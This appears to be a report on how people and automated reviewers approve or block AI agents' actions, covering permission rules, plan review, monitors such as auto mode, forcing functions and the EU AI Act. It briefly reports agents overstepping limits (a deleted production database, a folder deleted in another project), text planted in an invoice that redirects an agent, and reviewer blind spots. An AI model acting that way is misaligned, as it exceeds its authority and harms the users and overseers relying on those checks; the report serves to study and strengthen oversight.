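An enforced rule can still allow too much. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

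### When users wrote the rules

Yan's experiment on everyday tasks, described earlier, had 113 participants in three groups. The first group decided whether to approve each of the agent's 18 actions, 7 of which were oversteps. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group began by writing a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule allowed the agent to act automatically, required it to ask first or prohibited the action.

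| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 97 of 245 (39.6%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided whether to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the rate under automated review, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomization, but both gaps were larger among the 94 people who took part before that change.

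The rules didn't achieve this by letting more of the useful work through. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions when they approved everything and 96.9% with the automated reviewer. In the original randomized sample, the completion rate was less than one percentage point higher with rules than with automated review.

Most participants used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 oversteps and the "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 came back to the participants as prompts, and they approved 133 of them (66.8%). People who approved every action had allowed only 40.3% of the same kinds of overstep. If the rule writers had answered their prompts at that lower rate, the number of oversteps carried out would have been

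15 + (199 × 40.3%) ≈ 95

or 39% of the total, about the same as with per-action approval. The loss of protection therefore came from the answers to the prompts rather than from actions that ran automatically.

Some of this difference may arise because people with "never" rules, who were probably more cautious, received no prompts for the actions those rules covered. But counting all 31 of those actions as refusals would still give an approval rate of 58% (133 of 230). The experiment can't show why people became more permissive. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already taken precautions. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well a procedure protects them.

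A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two oversteps without stopping any required action, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants' caution about fixed rules was reasonable, since they didn't know what would happen that day. For spending, sending and deleting, "never" would have stopped required actions as well as oversteps. Narrower rules, such as one for each recipient or amount, might have led more people to commit to a rule in advance.

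Rules may save more time the longer people use them. Writing them took about 31 of the 129 seconds, so a second day under the same rules might take about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything. However, software has to recognize which actions a rule covers. In Yan's separate test of a model that sorted tools into such categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The participants' results don't include these errors, because a researcher had checked the categories beforehand.

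### A permission with limits

People also write rules while the agent is working, often without thinking of them as rules. In many products, a click on "always allow" for an email tool covers every later message, whatever the recipient or attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that offers narrower choices. When an agent tries to search the sales folder for prices, the user can allow all searches within that folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home directory, the software prompts the user again.

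Sixteen people completed three tasks with this tool and three with a conventional interface. They chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with the new tool, and an unlimited one in 13.3% with the conventional interface. The bounded permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, which then ran without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred the new tool and one had no preference.

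The study shows that people use bounded permissions when software offers them, but it reports no catch rate. When the agent crosses a boundary, the user gets another prompt and may approve that too, as Yan's participants often did. But a careless click exposes one folder instead of the whole disk. Li and colleagues also tested their own product, on 16 volunteers recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts.

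Participants could also state a limit in plain language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). The software turned 45 of 48 such statements into working rules. It failed on vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos". The user who allowed the auditor "summary totals only" might also need a more precise rule, because the software has to distinguish a total from an invoice row.

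### The plan as a stand-in for the work

The planning stage seems to be a good point for human judgment, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan is short enough to read, and users can compare it with their goal while the goal is fresh, but it only describes what the agent intends to do.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Many put considerable effort into planning: they drafted the plan with the agent, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. Afterwards, several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and corrected anything he disliked, but "I don't care what it does in between."

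The developers had other shortcuts for checking finished work:

- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct. One imagined never reading the code again if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted.
- They skimmed the agent's summary and looked for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in the programming language Go, which he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

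One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can share a misunderstanding.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read. Few of the developers watched an agent closely as it worked. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so watching gained them little. Correcting an agent partway through a task could also be inefficient. One developer found that a misdirected agent rarely got back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the instruction and started again.

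The interviews took place in July and August 2025, mostly with employees of the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so we can't infer from them how common each habit is. But they show why a sensible plan might not protect a user. In the invoice case, the agent could have presented a good plan before it opened the invoices, because the planted text changed its behaviour only afterwards. To protect the user, the approved plan would have to limit the later actions, for example by specifying which file the agent may attach and what that file may contain.

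### Inspection after the work

The finished work can show problems that don't appear in any plan, but reading it takes time. Several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood an agent's code less well than their own. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. If the agent corrects a mistake, it may also alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to review the whole change again.

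Inspection works better if the agent's changes aren't final. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system in which software reverses any command the approver blocks and tells the agent why. It also tests YoloFS, a file system that summarizes the changes after every command and holds them in a staging area before they reach the user. Both let someone judge what a command did instead of guessing from its text. They suit changes to files, but no software can reliably recall an email or a payment that has left the company.

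A company can reduce how much its checkers read by having them inspect only doubtful cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agents that audited patient records. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a policy then determined which audits went to a clinician.

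Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%, a difference of 96 audits per 1,000 for a clinician to read. The second system probably needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. A system that just meets the target still gets almost a quarter of its audits wrong, so a hospital would probably need more review than either figure suggests.

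### An automated reviewer with a person behind it

An automated reviewer can examine every action without getting tired, and in Anthropic's test one blocked 89% of the planted commands. Such a reviewer can also select the requests that most need a person's attention.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The reviewer flags 83% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the legitimate ones, and passes everything it flags to a person. On average, the person sees

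(10 × 83%) + (9,990 × 0.4%) ≈ 48 requests

of which about 8 are dangerous. That is one in six instead of one in a thousand, so the person has much more reason to read each request carefully. At 100 requests a day, a prompt would appear about every second working day. The price is that roughly two dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them.

The two rates in this example are Anthropic's own figures for an early version of auto mode. According to Yan's summary, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

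The reviewer misses some problems because it can't see all the relevant information. According to the software company WorkOS, auto mode removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools before the reviewer decides. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and text planted in a document can't reach the reviewer through the tool that opened it. But the tool's output may also contain the fact the reviewer needs to make the right decision. In the invoice case, the reviewer might see an email to a permitted recipient and a command that copies data, but not the rows themselves.

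Other misses depend on what the reviewer is looking for. Li and colleagues collected 50 real sessions from six developers and found 291 tool calls that went beyond what the user had authorized. When they replayed the sessions, auto mode blocked 6 of the 291, while their own tool flagged 278. In one session, the agent was working in one project and then deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files.

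The 285 crossings were not necessarily dangerous actions that auto mode missed. The researchers defined a crossing as an action that went beyond earlier permissions, and a user may be happy for an agent to write to a second folder. Crossings made up a fifth of the 1,435 tool calls, so a prompt for each one would interrupt the user often. Li and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary, since auto mode looks for actions that are risky in themselves.

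Referring a case to a person can also undo a correct decision. The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment referred all seven oversteps to participants, who then approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped every overstep, but also 3 of the 11 required actions, including booking the user's airport ride. Participants approved nearly all of the required actions referred to them. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason for the referral, so a specific objection might have led to more refusals.

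WorkOS reports that when Claude Code blocks an action, the agent is told and can try something else, and that the software involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This keeps interruptions rare, but the user may not know about the first two blocked attempts.

A person may also defer to the reviewer, much as they deferred to the agent, because the reviewer's clearance gives them another reason to assume an action is safe. In Li and colleagues' study, 14 of 16 participants said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. All 16 said that if auto mode classified an action as safe but the researchers' tool would ask the user first, they would follow the tool. These stated opinions don't show how carefully people would read a request after hundreds of correct verdicts from a reviewer.

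An organization that can't review everything needs to know which reviews are worthwhile. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Whenever a simulated customer-service agent proposes a tool call, software randomly either runs the call or sends it to a second model, which can approve it, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Researchers can then estimate the value of reviewing each kind of action, such as changes to a database, by comparing how often the whole task succeeds after reviewed and unreviewed calls. A company could use the same method with human approvers, as long as every action in the test was harmless.

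### Does it help if the approver comes fresh?

The approver is often the person who gave the agent its task and guided it along the way. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to approve the actions of either an agent they have guided or one they have never worked with. It is therefore an open question whether having someone else approve the actions would lead to better decisions.

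There are good arguments for having either the user who set the task or a newcomer check the agent's work. The user knows about restrictions they never wrote down, but may have helped write the agent's plan and wants the task finished. A newcomer has fewer reasons to trust the agent but, like the outside checkers discussed earlier, may not know what the user wants.

The approval studies described earlier can't show whether people who haven't worked with an agent are better at checking it. Participants in the two smaller studies, who hadn't steered the agent, caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers, who had been working with it. But the studies also differed in workload and in how often bad requests appeared.

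A useful experiment would need three groups of checkers. The first would steer the agent and then decide whether to approve its actions. The second would have no earlier involvement and would see only the approval prompts. The third would also be new to the work, but would receive the original instruction and every restriction. Without this third group, newcomers might do poorly just because nobody had told them what the user wanted.

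Such a test is well within reach. Suppose that each person sees one dangerous request, and that the true catch rates in two groups are 45% and 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2.8² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170 people

or about 510 in total, roughly half as many as in Anthropic's test. The researchers would also have to measure false refusals.

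### What machine checkers gain from the agent's history

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in which the checker was a machine. A separate critic checked the work of agents built on seven coding models. The critic started with no memory of the agent's work and could run its own tests, but couldn't change anything. The agent then received the critic's findings and revised its work.

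In some runs the critic received only the task and the agent's changes, while in others it also received the full trace. The researchers also varied whether the critic worked from the task's requirements alone or also examined the agent's assumptions and claims. The table shows the average rise in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, compared with runs without extra verification. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from software projects.

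| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Task requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task and changes | Requirements and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task, changes and trace | Task requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task, changes and trace | Requirements and the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

All four arrangements helped, but the trace didn't consistently make the critic more useful. It was associated with larger gains on the command-line tasks but, on average, slightly smaller gains on the software problems. In a third test, human experts compared games and other visual products without knowing which ones a critic had checked. They favoured work from runs with a critic, and the margin was wider when the critic had seen only the task and the changes. The trace also raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%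 on the two coding tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the trace out by default.

A separate checker made a clearer difference. When the software rejected an agent's first attempt to finish and told it to keep working, the average gains were 2 to 6 points, and the cost rose by about 50% to 75%. A separate critic brought gains of 4 to 10 points and raised the cost by at most 25%. In one task, an agent had translated an old accounting program and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found a minus sign that the required record format didn't allow. The agent then fixed the error, which its own tests had missed.

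These results measure whether the agent finished its tasks, not how often the critic caught errors. A critic that raised many false objections could still score well if the agent ignored them or handled them without doing harm. The tasks also involved honest mistakes, with no planted text and no agent trying to win approval for a forbidden action. In either of those cases, a trace might be more valuable, because the changes alone may not show where the data came from. It might also be more dangerous, because the checker would read the agent's arguments and whatever text had misled it.

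## Which sign-off procedures make people check?

An approver can get the right request at the right moment, with the decisive fact on the screen, and still click yes without reading it. Employers can try to prevent this by changing what approvers must do before they answer, what happens to them afterwards, or how many requests they get. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues lists more than twenty such measures for AI agents but reports no experiment. Most of the evidence comes from people doing work other than approving AI agents' actions.

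| Measure | Where researchers tested it | Tested on approval of agents' actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Meal choices, psychiatric risk decisions | No; the closest test used AI-written plans for writing tasks |
| Giving a written reason | Students' use of AI writing suggestions | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Flight simulations | No |
| Machine failures during training | A process-control simulation | No |
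| Seeded errors with feedback | Visual search tasks | Only to measure catch rates, not to raise them |
| Fewer requests, shorter shifts | Watch-keeping, a simulated agent's everyday tasks | Partly, for the number of requests |

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to use it as their starting point. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes them think before they can accept that answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong.

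In one version, participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
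| Forcing (three versions) | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages in the table, they answered about 67% of those questions correctly with forcing and 72% without it. Both figures are rough, and the difference may be due to chance. But if an approver showed the same pattern and one request in 1,000 were dangerous, then for every 6,000 requests, forcing would stop about one more dangerous action and cause about 300 more mistakes on legitimate requests. Forcing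 therefore makes more sense for a few consequential requests than for every shell command.

The evidence that people dislike forcing is weaker than its reputation suggests. Participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a gap that chance could explain, though they found the system more complex with forcing (2.95 compared with 2.64). People who liked a system more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose its approval screen by user ratings might pick a less safe one. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, links this to an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

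People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. On the questions the AI got wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. This pattern fits a later study, *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures failed particularly among people who enjoy demanding thinking less.

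*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the method in a setting closer to agents, adding prompts to AI-generated plans for writing tasks, including one about the plan's assumptions. The stakes in writing tasks are lower than in payments, however, where a poor plan can lose money and not just time.

An approver can decide what *should* happen before seeing what the agent proposes, for instance by reading the contract and noting who is owed how much. The approver still can't be fully blind, because the request for approval reveals that the agent has proposed an action.

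If software has to comment before the person decides, a description of the case seems safer than advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended what to do, participants sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. By analogy, "this account is new" leaves an approver freer to make their own judgment than "approve" does.

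### Giving a reason

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software ask approvers a question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking people for a written reason both when they agree with the machine and when they disagree. If only disagreement requires a reason, refusing takes more work than approving, and people in Beck and colleagues' experiment objected less when objecting took an extra step.

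*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with students in a data science course. Each student drafted a short proposal and got eight suggestions from a language model, four of them deliberately flawed. For example, one flawed suggestion cited an invented theory, and another drew an illogical conclusion from the planned analysis. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

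| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| d' | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The last row alone could be due to chance, but the fall in accepted flaws is too large for that. The students who gave reasons accepted at least as many sound suggestions, so they didn't become warier in general. This is why d', calculated here from the pooled rates, rises so much.

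Requiring separate clicks seems to add little by itself. In a third group, which could accept the whole list at once, 32% did so, almost the same share as among students who had to click eight times. If a company splits one approval into eight, people may therefore still approve everything without checking.

Writing reasons takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about two minutes without written reasons and about five minutes with them, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. For an approver with 100 requests a day, that would add about 37 minutes. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether writing the reasons helped or only the extra time it took. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted to students that something was wrong.

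Many of the students' reasons were superficial. Students defended flawed suggestions with remarks such as "it's reasonable" or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it didn't fit their argument, so they might have accepted an equally false theory that did. Having to write a reason makes people use what they know, but it doesn't help when they lack the relevant knowledge.

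Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes judging an approver's reason by whether it states what would have reversed the decision. "Looks fine" fails this test. An approver could instead write, "The supplier confirmed the account by phone, and I would have refused if it had named another one," which an auditor can check by calling the supplier. The call could expose a made-up condition, but the auditor has nothing to check if the approver gives no condition. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own projects and one public record, so whether it helps approvers catch more errors remains untested.

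His counterexample is felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there departed from the same risk score in ways that differed by race, and nobody required them to record their reasons in a form others could assess. Economists found the pattern only later, when they analysed many cases together.

### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check more when they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), they made students in a flight simulation accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

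In the same researchers' study of professional pilots, described earlier, the pilots did not improve when told they were accountable. They may already have felt responsible, so the instruction had less effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task, and the interface.

Other evidence that motivation matters is indirect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers. The survey suggests that those workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly, but the experts' greater knowledge could explain the difference just as well. Beck and colleagues also offered a small bonus for accuracy,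 which had no meaningful effect.

Rewards can also discourage checking. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's risk predictions. When an explanation showed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. When their bonus depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were framed as purely financial, which suggests that they were avoiding an uncomfortable fact. An approver whose bonus depends on closing invoices quickly has a similar reason not to open the attachment.

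Approvers can also be held accountable for accuracy only if someone knows which of their decisions were accurate. Someone will eventually notice a misdirected payment, but may never notice that an auditor received rows instead of totals. Unless the employer plants errors or re-examines some approvals, approvers are accountable only for the mistakes that someone happens to find.

### Practice with a machine that fails

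Most training tells people that a machine can be wrong, but *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) examined the effect of letting them see it fail. In the study, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses. They still didn't verify everything, and the sample is too small to show reliably how often such training prevents someone from following a wrong diagnosis.

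The method would be easy to adapt to agents. A new approver could work through 20 past requests, including the invoice email with the raw rows, and learn after each answer what would have happened. The examples would need replacing regularly, because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes.

Such training can go too far and produce algorithm aversion, which *Advice from artificial intelligence* also describes. If half the training requests are bad, approvers may greatly overestimate how often real requests are bad and refuse too many legitimate actions. A better exercise would tell them how often each kind of failure occurs in real work.

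### Errors planted among real requests

Airports routinely use seeded errors. In a method called threat image projection, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener that it was fake after they have made a decision. This measures the screener's performance and makes weapons appear more often on screen than they do in luggage.

This second effect may be the more useful one. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues had shown this with simulated baggage searches, and in 2007 they reported that several attempts to correct it had failed. They succeeded when they interrupted the search with brief retraining periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback. People then kept their better habits for a while after targets became rare again. The participants were volunteers searching images in a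 laboratory, which is a different task from reading an agent's request.

For an approver, seeds also change the reward for checking. With one dangerous request in 1,000, a 30-second check that reveals half the problems was worth an approver's time only if a missed one would cost them about 17 hours. Suppose the employer adds one seed a day to 100 requests and a missed seed costs the approver as much as a missed real error. The share of bad requests rises to about 1.1%, and the threshold falls to

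30 seconds ÷ (0.011 × 0.5) ≈ 5,500 seconds

or about an hour and a half.

A company could also use seeds to detect when an approver needs relief. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed seed trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. The practice could also backfire, since approvers who fear for their jobs may refuse anything unfamiliar.

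Software that plants bad payments to test approvers must block those payments even if the approver allows them, and the approver must not be able to recognize them by their style or timing. With one planted request a day and one real danger every ten days, about ten of every eleven bad requests are tests. An approver who has noticed this may mistake a real fraud for a test and fail to warn anyone. Every refusal therefore has to start the same response, and the software should reveal that a request was planted only after the approver has reported it.

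### Fewer requests and shorter shifts

Zhong and colleagues describe users who turned off approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In Li and colleagues' study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully. There is only weak direct evidence that the obvious remedy, sending people fewer requests, makes them check better.

In Anthropic's test, limiting prompts so that everyone kept refusing at the rate seen early in a session would still have let through five of every six planted commands. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 prompts instead of 18 approved a slightly larger share of the agent's oversteps. Those sessions lasted about two minutes, too short for anyone to tire, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day. But the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people read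 them.

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Approving an agent's actions is less monotonous, because requests differ and arrive between other tasks, so the half-hour figure can't serve as a rule for approvers. It does support short shifts for people who do nothing but approve.

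Limiting how many requests people review requires a way to choose which ones they still see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix. When they aren't, it matters that people get worse at noticing an agent's failures as those failures become rarer.

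Software shouldn't relax its checks just because a user keeps clicking "allow". Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or delivery pressure rather than a wish to let the agent decide next time. Employers could watch for fading attention by tracking whether approvers spend less time on each request as the day goes on, or no longer take longer over complicated ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest both signs.

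### The power to refuse

All these measures help people notice a problem. Noticing is useless if refusing costs the approver more than approving does. Suppose an approver has checked a request and believes that it is bad with probability P. If the approver thinks only of their own interests, they refuse when

P × L > (1 − P) × D, or P > D ÷ (D + L)

where L is the penalty they expect for allowing a bad action and D the penalty for holding up a legitimate one.

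If the blame for a bad approval is ten times as severe as the reprimand for a delay, the approver will refuse any action they think has at least a 9% chance of being bad. But if only one bad approval in ten is traced back to the person who gave it, the expected blame equals the reprimand, and the approver will refuse only when the action seems more likely bad than good. If a bad payment would cost €180,000 and a needless delay €200, the employer would want the approver to refuse at a chance of about 0.1%. Training can't close this gap, because the approver is responding correctly to the penalties.

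An employer can close it by not counting delays against approvers, and by choosing an approver who doesn't benefit from the action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. Approvers also need someone to back them when a manager pushes for the payment, because without that support they can't refuse in practice, even if their job description says they can.

Authority and blame often fall on different people. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human can absorb the responsibility when a complex automated system fails. The Straits Times column on human control of AI, which quotes her 2019 paper, adds that blaming the person who made the final decision may be unfair and may also prevent employers from fixing the system around them. A user who approved the invoice email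 would fit the description, because their name is on the log even though the prompt hid the raw rows.

The same column reports that Amazon has said junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. This gives the decision to someone who is more likely to spot a fault and can more easily say no. The column doesn't report whether faulty changes have become rarer.

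Sign-off by a senior engineer may not be enough. If five engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, their senior colleague spends five hours a day on reviews. If the company doesn't free those hours, the reviews will get shorter. The check is also primed, because the senior engineer starts from a change that an AI system has written and a colleague has already accepted. And the rule makes the senior engineer responsible for code they neither wrote nor requested. Amazon could test whether the rule works by comparing the faults that reach its live systems before and after it took effect, but it would have to account for any change in how much code its engineers produce with AI.

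In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm, by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting the agency and the vendor pass responsibility to the official overseeing it. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to submit the evidence to public review, before using the system.

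His objection applies fairly strongly to approval prompts, which companies introduce without publishing catch rates. That doesn't mean companies should remove them. An approver who stops one dangerous action in seven is still better than no approver, as long as the company doesn't give the agent wider access because it assumes the approver will stop all seven.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can, among other things:

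- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system,
- intervene, or stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

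Article 14 adds a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. The user may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The rule doesn't require anyone to hide the first verdict from the second person, so two officers could probably satisfy its wording with the kind of primed check that helped the nurses in Sydney very little.

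These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding and office agents fall into neither group. For example, paying a supplier's invoice isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't govern approval of the payment, though a company could still model its approval process on that article.

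The duty of awareness is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias resist it better, but the evidence for this is poor. In Tao and colleagues' study, every student saw an on-screen warning that AI content can include mistakes, yet nearly a third of those who didn't have to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions. The doctors in the trial of faulty diagnostic advice had completed 20 hours of training on AI, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores.

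Training people about thinking errors has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about such errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, and a study in which similar training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. In Skitka and colleagues' crew experiment, training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

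A provider could respond to Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias with just a warning and a training slide. The requirement that people can override the system is easier to check, because an inspector can test whether the stop button works. Neither requirement guarantees that people will catch a good share of the system's errors.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier invoices. It proposes paying €180,000 to a pump manufacturer that the company has used for years. The invoice arrived with an email saying the manufacturer has changed banks. This may be true, or a fraudster may have sent the email.

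Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone: the consequences of an error, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an adversary may be involved. This payment is large, hard to recover and attractive to criminals. It isn't due for two weeks, and someone can verify it with a phone call. A person should therefore decide whether to approve it, and they have time to check it properly.

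1. **The payment software stops the transfer.** A fixed rule holds every payment above €50,000 and every first payment to a new account. The agent can prepare a transfer but has no password to release one, and it can't decide that the rule doesn't apply.
2. **Leila, the approver, writes down what she expects.** She works in accounts and didn't give the agent its task. Before she sees the request, the software shows her the contract, the purchase order and the delivery note. She enters the supplier, the amount and the last four digits of the account on file, 4471.
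3. **The software shows her the actual payment.** It takes the details from the payment system and the mail server, not from the agent. The amount matches, but the account ends in 9026. The screen states that the company has never paid this account, that the number came from yesterday's email, and that the bank may be unable to recall the transfer. It shows no recommendation and none of the agent's reasons.
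4. **Leila calls the supplier.** She uses the phone number in the contract, because a fraudster would have put their own number in the email. She asks the supplier to read out its account number. If she read it out herself and asked for a yes, she would be repeating the nurse's mistake with the bottle of paracetamol.
5. **She records her decision and what would have changed it.** If the supplier says that it hasn't changed banks, she refuses and notes that its own statement of the new number would have led her to approve.
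6. **Omar, a second approver, decides separately.** He gets the same documents and a recording of the call, but not Leila's decision. One refusal is enough to stop the payment, and only the finance director can overrule it, in writing.
7. **The software carries out exactly what they decided.** An approval covers this amount and this account, and any change cancels it. After a refusal, the agent can't submit the payment again in another form until a person reopens the case.

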